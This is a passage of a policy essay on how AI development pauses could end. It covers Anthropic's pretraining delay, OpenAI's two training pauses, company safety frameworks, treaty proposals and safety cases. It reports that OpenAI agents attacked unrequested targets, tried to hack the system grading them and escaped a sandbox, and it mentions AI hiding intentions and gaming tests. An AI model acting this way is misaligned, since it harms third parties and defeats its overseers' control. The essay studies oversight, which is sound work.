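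Lifland and colleagues' rules would at first be much easier for an official to apply. A company with 100,000 identical AI chips would have to use at least 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for published safety research, leaving at most 5,000 for everything else, including training a more capable model. Auditors with enough access could check this. Under the nine-month rule, which they could check with a calendar, a model that finished training on 1 January 2027 could not be used to help with AI research until 1 October.

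But these rules measure how fast a company can move, and a company could obey them while slowly building something dangerous. Lifland and colleagues call the rules imperfect proxies for risk, so they would have the government test how capable the models are, partly with private tests that companies can't prepare for, and adjust the shares of computing power based on the results.

The 1% risk limit deals with safety directly, but it is far harder to apply. A risk of 1% per month adds up to about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so by their standard a company that stayed at the limit for a year would have run too much risk. The total risk also depends on whether the limit covers each company or the whole industry. If five companies each ran a separate 1% risk, the total would be nearly 5% per month.

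Nobody could check the figure against experience. Even for an ordinary kind of accident, it would take about 25 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the monthly risk was below 1%, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. The assessors would have to rely on tests of the models and on arguments about what those tests mean. If one assessor estimated 0.5% and another 3%, the official could not settle the disagreement by measurement.

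Lifland and colleagues accept that such assessments are subjective, and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. They still think a limit on risk would be ideal if the government ran it well, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods even when those were less efficient. By December 2026, though, they were arguing that such assessments were not yet the right way to slow AI development. An official applying the 1% limit would depend on expert opinion almost as heavily as one looking for a scientific consensus, even though the limit looks like the most exact condition in any of the seven proposals.

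## How AI companies say they will resume work they have held back

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work on their most capable models in 2026. Neither waited for a law or for its rivals, so each also had to decide for itself when to resume.

### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a broad body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It would use the delay mainly to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights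 can run the model.

January is a target, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Pretraining therefore can't start until at least six weeks have passed and Anthropic has judged its own progress satisfactory. Amodei didn't define the higher standard when he announced the delay, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had met it or had just decided to stop waiting.

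Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who come from other organisations but have roughly the access of an employee. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described the job of such evaluators as verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. They could confirm that Anthropic has postponed the training run, but would find it much harder to confirm that it has met a standard it hasn't defined. The job as Amodei described it also doesn't include a veto.

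No incident triggered the delay, and Amodei said there was no credible concern that one had occurred. After a reactor trip, staff learn what they have to repair by finding the cause. In this case nothing had broken, so the restart criterion has to come entirely from the standard.

The security half of that standard looks testable. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei wants auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to find out how well AI companies protect their weights. Anthropic could let an outside team attack its systems for a month and start pretraining only if the team failed to reach the weights. Alignment is harder to test because the new model doesn't exist before pretraining. Anthropic can test older models and judge whether its methods are improving, but it will have to guess how well those methods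 will work on a more capable model.

The company has been more specific about the effort it is making. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to alignment and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others. It is also replacing outside software with its own code, to make the weights harder to steal. Even this much effort isn't evidence that the problem has been solved, as the NRC found at the Cooper nuclear plant.

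### Held-back releases

Amodei disclosed two other restrictions in the same essay. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. Eadicicco (2026) reported the release pause under the headline *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

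Engineers can test a classifier by sending it 1,000 attempts at misuse and counting how many it misses. Someone still has to choose an acceptable number of misses and make sure that the attempts resemble what real attackers would try.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he later cited a four-month delay to a model called Mythos in defending the company's record. But when a company holds back a finished model, its staff can still use it, possibly to help build the next one. If the company delays pretraining instead, the more capable model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can misuse it, steal it or let it escape.

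### Waiting periods

Anthropic is trying out a waiting period for new AI models. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei wrote in September that this had already begun across the industry and had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer. He worries that a new model might start work on its successor before any human has studied it properly, and he thinks 14 days is enough to prevent the tightest version of this loop. Reece (2026), a software developer, agrees in the blog entry *Today's AI safety posts* that the wait would limit the "recursive" part.

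For legislation, Amodei proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could increase substantially. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". (The nine-month rule that Lifland and colleagues suggested for US companies would be at least three times as long.)

This rule releases the model after a fixed time, so to check compliance an auditor needs only the date training finished and a record of how the company used the model. But if researchers find something alarming on day 13, a 14-day rule still lets the company start using the model for capabilities research the next day. The legislative version is better in this respect because the agency could lengthen the wait.

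The date may also be less clear than it sounds. If a company improves one model in ten small steps instead of training a new one, it could argue that no single step made the model "significantly" more capable and so never start the countdown, even though the tenth version might be far more capable than the first.

### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, has estimated how far each of these measures would push back two milestones. The first is AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research. The second is AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median estimates:

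| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The group's model simulates the feedback loop. Better AI does more of the coding and chooses better experiments, which helps researchers find more efficient ways to train an even better AI. During a waiting period, researchers have to use an older AI than the best one available.

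The delay grows as each model helps build the next. In an extreme hypothetical case where each model could be built only with its predecessor's help, a 14-day wait at each step would make the first successor two weeks late, the second four weeks late and the third six. Real delays should build up more slowly, because people and older models keep working during the wait. The group estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

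The figures are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The delay would shrink if companies could exempt small improvements. The 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI progress is accelerating, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

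The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company will presumably have better methods when pretraining starts.

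Amodei, on the other hand, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research would make up some of the delay, "but far from all". Amodei was comparing companies, whereas Lifland was asking when dangerous AI will exist. A developer whose next model arrives six weeks late may well lose customers, but the delay can still do very little to postpone the danger.

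The six weeks can still be useful. If Anthropic secures its weights before the new model exists, a thief has less chance of stealing the model, even if the delay is short. But Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be far too little.

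### OpenAI's two pauses

The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, named in part after a company that hosts AI models, triggered OpenAI's first pause. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system that was grading their performance. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules.

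OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a temporary slowdown that included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, so the company seems to have restarted smaller runs first.

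Within a month, OpenAI had to pause training again after its agents escaped in September from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other computer systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after the first incident had been insufficient.

Much the same happened with the trip breakers at Salem in 1983. OpenAI had found and corrected faults before resuming, but either it had missed part of the cause or its check on the repair was too easy. It could have tested the repair harder by letting capable agents try to break out of the improved sandbox, with the sandbox cut off from the internet, before restarting ordinary training. This would have taken longer and carried some risk.

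OpenAI did write an exact rule for stopping. According to TechSpot, its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore misbehave for about an hour before anyone had to stop it, or longer if the alert came late. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

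If staff find that the alert was false, that finding can serve as the restart criterion. After a real breach, a lack of new alerts would be very little evidence that restarting is safe, because a paused agent doesn't set off alarms. Staff would need to know how the agent got out and whether other agents could use the same route.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold.

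This would create a series of halts, each with a restart criterion. OpenAI had been moving towards the idea for some months. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, he said OpenAI was prepared to hold back further scaling when necessary, though he didn't announce a slowdown then.

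OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance each time has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it an even chance has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. In general, if a model gave *N* correct words the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is 1 divided by the *N*th root of the product of those probabilities.

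Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it's a number, and companies could use it to compare models if they agreed on a common text that none of the models had trained on. But it measures ability, so it can show only that a model has reached a threshold, not that the model is safe enough to go past it. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more relevant but much harder to quantify.

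Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. Their proposal does outline what a developer must show, but that requirement depends mostly on the word "sufficient". Until someone defines it, the people who apply the limit will have nearly as much discretion as the people who write it.

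### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous abilities in a model to the safeguards it needs. Under these frameworks, work can in principle resume once the required safeguards are in place. The companies differ more on how firmly they promise to stop than on this restart criterion.

Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet follow the safety procedures they required. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

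The second version, in October 2024, gave the final decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". It also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

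Nine months later, the company delayed pretraining even though its policy did not require it to. Because the delay rests on a recent decision by its managers, they can also end it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. For a "Critical" model, it also requires them during development, so the early evidence about Astra mattered before anyone outside the company had used it. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The company said in 2026 that it planned to revise the framework again and to involve outside organisations.

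The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to judge the safety case adequate before a model that had reached a critical level of capability could go on general release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind added that whether it followed these procedures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

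So a rival's conduct could affect whether each of the three companies resumes work. One reasonable argument for this is that if somebody else has already released a model that can help people make weapons, a second company protects almost nobody by holding back a similar one. But every company can use the same argument. If one developer cuts its safeguards, a second can cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third can cite them both, and each will be right that its own contribution to the risk is small. OpenAI's requirement to announce the change at least makes this harder to do quietly.

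### Whether companies should decide for themselves

The best argument for letting companies decide is that they can act now. Amodei and Altman both want legislation or shared standards, but their companies didn't have to wait for either before stopping. A company's staff also know its systems better than any regulator does, as a reactor's operators know their plant.

Some of Anthropic's defenders think its other actions make the delay believable. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, stressed the cost of moving so many researchers to safety work. He also thought it rational for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone, if it believes AI is more likely to go well in its own hands than in a rival's. The argument depends heavily on that belief, which most of its rivals presumably hold about themselves.

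Another commenter, Archimedes, asked how anyone could know that the delay was real. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and needed the computing power for later stages of training, so it would have paused pretraining anyway. A third commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more directly by comparing what the company had planned to run in November with what it actually ran.

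Commercial pressure is the obvious objection. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a record offering that raised $81 billion. The company disclosed the delay 11 days later, so it is hard to argue that it simply did what new shareholders would like. The harder test will come in January if its safety staff want more time and a competitor has just released a better model. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman as saying that safety rather than business pressure must determine OpenAI's speed. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which is some evidence that he means it.

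In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei as believing that competent, careful work can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz accepts that this may be true of current systems, but considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he's right, an honest company could meet its own standard and still be wrong to restart. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point about OpenAI's first pause. He told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that people who want to stay in charge of their civilisation need more than a "unilateral temporary pause".

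Amodei also opposes leaving the final decision to companies. He proposes that the government be able to block the training or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He still prefers an official's disputed judgment to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

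## Whether restart conditions should be fixed before a pause begins

Anthropic announced its pretraining delay without defining the standard that would end it. That may be tolerable for one company and six weeks. A government that stopped a whole industry for years would be asking for much more trust, and there is a case for agreeing the restart conditions first. It has three premises:

1. Without agreed conditions, a pause may never end.
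2. It may end too early, because whoever is in charge gives in to pressure.
3. It may run its full length without anyone doing the work that would make it safer to resume.

There is a political argument too, since a pause without any terms for resuming may never attract enough support to happen.

Each premise faces a serious objection. Nobody yet knows what evidence would justify a restart, developers can game a fixed test, and people can write the conditions after the pause begins. These objections mostly concern evidence, so they apply much less to deciding in advance who decides on a restart or what happens if nobody acts.

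### Pauses that never end

After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months. They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Public opposition to nuclear power more than doubled within a year of the accident.

An AI pause could become permanent in much the same way. A government might keep extending a temporary ban, or it might leave AI development legal but write safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change would have a reason to support each extension, even if they had never worried about extinction.

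An endless halt isn't always a failure. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union started again in 1961, but a 1963 treaty banned all tests except underground ones, and few people want to resume the other kinds. The worry about an endless ban on AI is that it would also rule out enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases.

Even if the law allowed AI development to restart after a pause, there might be no money for it. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that only two basic forces drive AI progress. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, works slowly, while rising investment depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment. wolajacy expects a restart to be difficult once that momentum is lost, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI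 winter", a long period with little funding. wolajacy also thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk to humanity's survival.

Katja Grace wants the public to hear more about the costs of unchecked AI development. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she considers it unlikely that the world would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, and she finds the fear of this hard to understand. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses help with the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters believe. She also asks why anyone should make a huge sacrifice to keep the decision with people alive now, as if future people would be less able to make it.

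Grace's argument works best for things people badly want. Germany had other ways to make electricity. Japan had more reason to want its reactors back, and it did restart some, though very slowly, with 15 of 54 restarted after 15 years. Her reply doesn't fully answer wolajacy, because people can remember that AI is valuable and still lack the money to build it. But investors did come back after the AI winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s.

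The worry about money also conflicts with another common worry about pauses, the "overhang", which is the unused capability that builds up while chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it halved every two and a half years during a ten-year pause, a developer could buy 16 times as much computing for the same money by the end. Restarting would then be cheaper, so the lost investment would matter less. It would also be more dangerous, because the first new model could be far more capable than the last one before the pause. People who foresaw this might well vote to extend the pause, which would increase the overhang further.

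A published restart condition would reassure investors only if they could predict when developers would meet it. A fixed date is the most predictable condition, but it is also the least related to safety.

### Nobody knows what evidence would be enough

A condition based on safety has a different problem, which is that it might be too hard to meet. Many researchers fear that an advanced AI could hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. If developers had to *prove* that a new system was safe, they might not manage it for decades, so a strict condition could cause the endless pause it was supposed to prevent.

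*We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, says that information security could take years to build up and that alignment needs breakthroughs nobody can put a timeline on, so even decades might or might not be enough. The essay still favours a global pause in a world where everyone shares its view of the risks. That seems consistent, because there can be good reason to stop without knowing when it will be safe to resume.

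Geoffrey Irving, who proposed that a company's pause should end if its rivals don't join it, is more pessimistic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If the claim in his title is right, some of the evidence an official would most like to see will not arrive in time to use.

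A government can still choose in advance whether a pause continues or ends by default. A law could require the legislature to vote every two years on whether to extend the pause. Legislators would have to decide what evidence to look for, but the pause couldn't continue merely because nobody had acted to end it. The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues has a weaker version of this, a review conference every three years.

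### The costs of restraint

How much an endless pause matters depends on what is lost by pausing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) discusses these losses at length. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. He calls a pause or slowdown "capability restraint" and treats it as one of three things that developing AI safely depends on, along with progress on safety itself and the ability to evaluate risk.

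Carlsmith's basic argument is that safety work takes time. Anyone who accepts that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but opposes slowing down, is in effect planning to die if it does. He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would use quite a lot of restraint as AI became powerful enough to transform the world. He finds the case strongest for "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to stop in case stronger evidence shows that stopping is necessary.

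He weighs this against several drawbacks. Delay keeps the benefits of safe superintelligence from people alive today, and it may leave civilisation exposed to other dangers for longer. A badly run slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, and an overhang of stored-up progress could hurt a society that hadn't adapted to it. He worries most that international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that it might make unwise concessions to authoritarian states.

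Amodei gives the danger from authoritarian states more weight. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because such states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gives no restart condition, so presumably the company would need to change its mind again before restarting.

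Some of these drawbacks grow with time. As algorithms improve, people can do more with whatever chips escape the controls, so governments would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. Extensive enough monitoring would require a police state, which might be hard to dismantle when the pause ended. The benefits probably grow more slowly, since each of the first few years of extra safety research is likely to be worth more than the thirtieth. At some point a pause could do more harm than good. Nobody can calculate that point now, which is a reason to prefer regular reviews to an end date chosen at the start.

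### Pressure to restart and ways to cheat

The people who want to end a halt often know the most about the work, and they may be losing money every day. If no restart condition was set beforehand, they can say that enough has changed, and it is hard to contradict them. A written condition gives their opponents a standard for judging that claim.

Writing a condition down doesn't protect it from pressure, though. Japan's nuclear regulator had a clear five-year deadline for anti-terrorism facilities, but relaxed it a few months before a running reactor was due to miss it. An AI restart rule would need some protection against being relaxed in the same way, such as a requirement that a different body approve any change.

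Developers can also aim at a condition that is fixed in advance. The earlier a government publishes a test, the longer companies have to train their models for those particular questions. An AI that can hide its intentions might pass the test even without its developer's help.

Limits on resources have the same weakness. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls them easy to measure and agree to, but also fairly easy to game. The plan in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, shows how much care the definitions need. Companies would regularly disclose how they used their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on making models more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. The disclosure separately lists the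 2% of customer computing that the company also trains on, and the plan appears to count this towards the capabilities total. Otherwise a company could report collecting training data as serving customers. It could still try to report an experiment as a product test.

Leaving the restart decision to an official's discretion stops companies from gaming a fixed test, but lets them lobby the official instead. It might work better for the government to set in advance what the tests cover and who decides, but keep the questions secret and replace them often. Outsiders would find it harder to check a decision based on secret tests, so someone independent would have to see them.

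### Writing the conditions during the pause

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power used for capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to put a more durable policy in place. Otherwise, the world would face the same danger a year later.

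Agreeing on restart conditions in advance could keep a pause from being wasted, because everyone would know what had to be done during it. At Salem in 1983, the plant's owner knew which repairs and tests it had to finish before the reactor could run again. Without such a list, a six-month AI pause might be spent on conferences.

People have written good restart conditions during a halt. The biologists who deferred some gene-splicing experiments in July 1974 began with a loose condition and developed graded safety rules over the next two years. Nobody could have written those rules at the start, and waiting for them before pausing would have let the experiments continue. In Irving's version of a company pause, the company would likewise work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen its first definition.

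Carlsmith has the best reply to this. He calls halting further progress "red-lighting", and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". Green-lighting is harder to design. If several countries have to evaluate a new model together, they may need to share algorithms and other secrets, and he expects it to be especially hard to get them to agree to that. They could begin with red-lighting and design green-lighting later. But if some development continues despite the halt, or the halt can't last long, the countries may need a way to approve safe progress quickly, when they have barely started to negotiate one.

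Negotiators of an AI pause would have a harder task than the biologists of 1974, because they would include rival governments. The biologists belonged to one profession, and most of them wanted to get back to the same experiments.

Leicht doubts that halting AI and later resuming in a worse position makes sense, and he prefers "pacing", which means choosing how fast development goes. But he expects that politicians will soon want to slow AI down. If no clever method is ready, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as closing a laboratory or two, banning new models or telling chief executives that AI may no longer improve itself. Such rules are unlikely to include careful terms for resuming.

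### Whether the superintelligence treaty needs an exit plan

Supporters of Plan A and of the draft treaty have had a version of this argument. Both groups want governments to control the race to superintelligence, but Plan A lets development continue slowly under supervision, while the treaty stops it.

Some Plan A supporters complain that the treaty has no exit plan. Besides the missing end date, they object that it restricts AI research so heavily that it would also slow alignment research, delaying the results that might justify ending the halt. They would rather let researchers study models as capable as they can safely control, and use those models as assistants. They also doubt that the treaty would survive long enough, because similar agreements often broke down in the several war games they have run.

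The treaty's defenders answer that it creates an international body with the power to change the rules. Once researchers have credible arguments that a system is safe, the body can judge those arguments. The defenders see no value in writing anything more specific now, since people will be better informed later. Safety researchers held up by a lack of computing power can ask the body for more.

A Plan A supporter can reply that a body which approves new models whenever the safety argument is good enough is running something very like Plan A. This is probably right, so the disagreement is smaller than it first looks. Both sides expect officials to judge safety arguments that nobody has written yet. They disagree more about whether researchers should develop those arguments over decades with small models or sooner with powerful ones.

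The complaint about research is the stronger one. The treaty's suggested conditions for ending the pause include years of successful alignment work, so rules that hold back this work also delay the end of the pause. Asking for more computing power could help, but the US and Chinese governments would each have to trust that the other's researchers were working on safety. The defenders have the better case on the wording of the conditions, because a precise test written in 2025 for a decision in 2045 would be little more than a guess.

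### Safety cases as the gate

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, seems like a good way to avoid fixing a test too early. The developer chooses the evidence that suits its system, and a reviewer decides whether the argument holds. The government only has to require the developer to make a safety case.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post for the AI Futures Project, describes how safety cases would control AI development. Before deploying a model, a company would have to make a safety case, which is a convincing argument that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors weren't convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns and they accepted its safety case.

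Westover thinks this would work badly even with perfect auditors. He imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company could obey the box and still lose its algorithms to thieves, who might use them to build something dangerous. He compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

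A promise to stop later is also less believable than stopping now, so it does less to persuade other countries to join. And companies would have a reason to avoid releasing their models or running tests in which the models might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

Most of these points concern when to start a halt. Once a halt is in place, regulators no longer have to allow for the time it takes to stop, but they do need to know at what point the activity becomes dangerous before they let it resume. Reviewers could also address theft by asking for evidence about the company's security as well as its model.

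Westover's other main objection applies fully to a restart. He argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them for approval. The likely result is "safetywashing", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before but with a stamp of approval. Without a clear standard, auditors might also favor some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

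He also lists, as a smaller problem, that the method might pause development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. This is consistent with the criticism that the method makes approval too easy. If auditors' decisions have little to do with the real risk, they can approve a dangerous model from a persuasive company and also block a harmless one from a company that argues badly.

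Westover would start with rules that don't depend on safety cases, such as a six-month wait before companies can use a new model for AI research. He thinks the security failures and AI incidents of 2026 already show that developing AI at full speed isn't safe, so slowing down doesn't require a better science of risk first. Meanwhile, researchers would develop that science, and governments would try to agree on an international ban lasting until somebody knows how to build powerful AI safely.

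Somebody would then have to decide that this moment had arrived, and would presumably ask for a structured argument, with evidence, that the proposed system was safe enough. Westover gives good reasons not to rely on safety cases now, but his plan seems to need something like one at the end.

Amodei is more hopeful about gates than the AI Futures Project is. Lifland reports that he favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Gates are attractive because they respond to how careful a company is, while a cap on computing power slows careful and careless companies alike. Leicht takes a middle position, listing safety gates alongside limits on resources and limits on the speed of progress. He thinks that lasting control of the pace will need all three, one after another.

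Some Plan A supporters think a weaker kind of safety case, based on *control*, would be enough for now. The developer would have to show that monitoring and restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it, but not that the model has good goals. Engineers can test such a claim, for instance by telling a model to break out of its restrictions and seeing whether it succeeds. This method might cover models somewhat more capable than people, at least in some fields, but its supporters don't claim that it would work for superintelligence. A control-based safety case could therefore justify restarting work on the next model or two, but would leave open how to justify later, more dangerous restarts.

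### A design, a price and a funder

The halts in other fields ended with the help of things that AI may not have.

A reactor has a design to return to. Engineers know roughly what the pressure and temperature should be at each level of power, and after a trip they can compare the plant's behaviour with its official safety analysis. After the repairs, operators restart the same machine.

Some AI halts are like this. If a company withdraws a model after an incident, it can return to an older one that people have used for months. If an agent escapes from a sandbox, staff know what the sandbox was supposed to do and can test whether it now works. The nuclear rules apply fairly well to these cases, including the rule that finding the cause and checking the protective equipment are separate jobs.

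Most AI pause proposals would stop work on the next model. Restarting would then mean building a model that nobody has run, with no record of its normal behaviour for comparison. A company could reduce the risk by studying each model before training a slightly larger one. That would give it recent experience to work from, though it couldn't be sure that the next model would behave like the last.

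A stock auction produces a clearing price, and nobody has to decide whether that price is right. AI developers also have plenty of numbers, including computing power, perplexity and test scores, but someone still has to judge what a good test score implies about a model's behaviour outside the test.

Mistakes also do less harm in an auction, because a stock that reopens too soon can simply pause again. A developer that resumed too early might not get a second chance, if anything like Irving's 50% is correct. For the same reason, it would be unwise to copy the collars that widen each time an auction fails. Waiting brings in more buyers, but it doesn't make an untested model safer. The auction rules are useful as a model in one respect, which is that everybody knows what follows a failed attempt. A company could say in advance when it would test again if it missed its safety standard, and who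 would see the results.

NIH could lift the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research with a single notice because it funded most of the affected work. An AI company has similar power over its own pause, and the US government would have it over a pause it imposed on American companies, but neither could decide for China. The 2012 halt in bird flu research also had no single authority that could decide for every country, and it ended in the Netherlands before it ended in the United States.

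Computer chips may be the closest thing AI has to a single funder. Carlsmith points out that the most advanced AI work needs huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments significant leverage. Countries that controlled the chips could withhold them to enforce a pause and release them gradually to end it. This leverage would weaken as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed, so it suits a pause of a few years better than one of several decades.

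Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to end an international pause. Each would want to verify that the other was resuming on the same terms, which might require them to show each other the algorithms they most want to keep secret.
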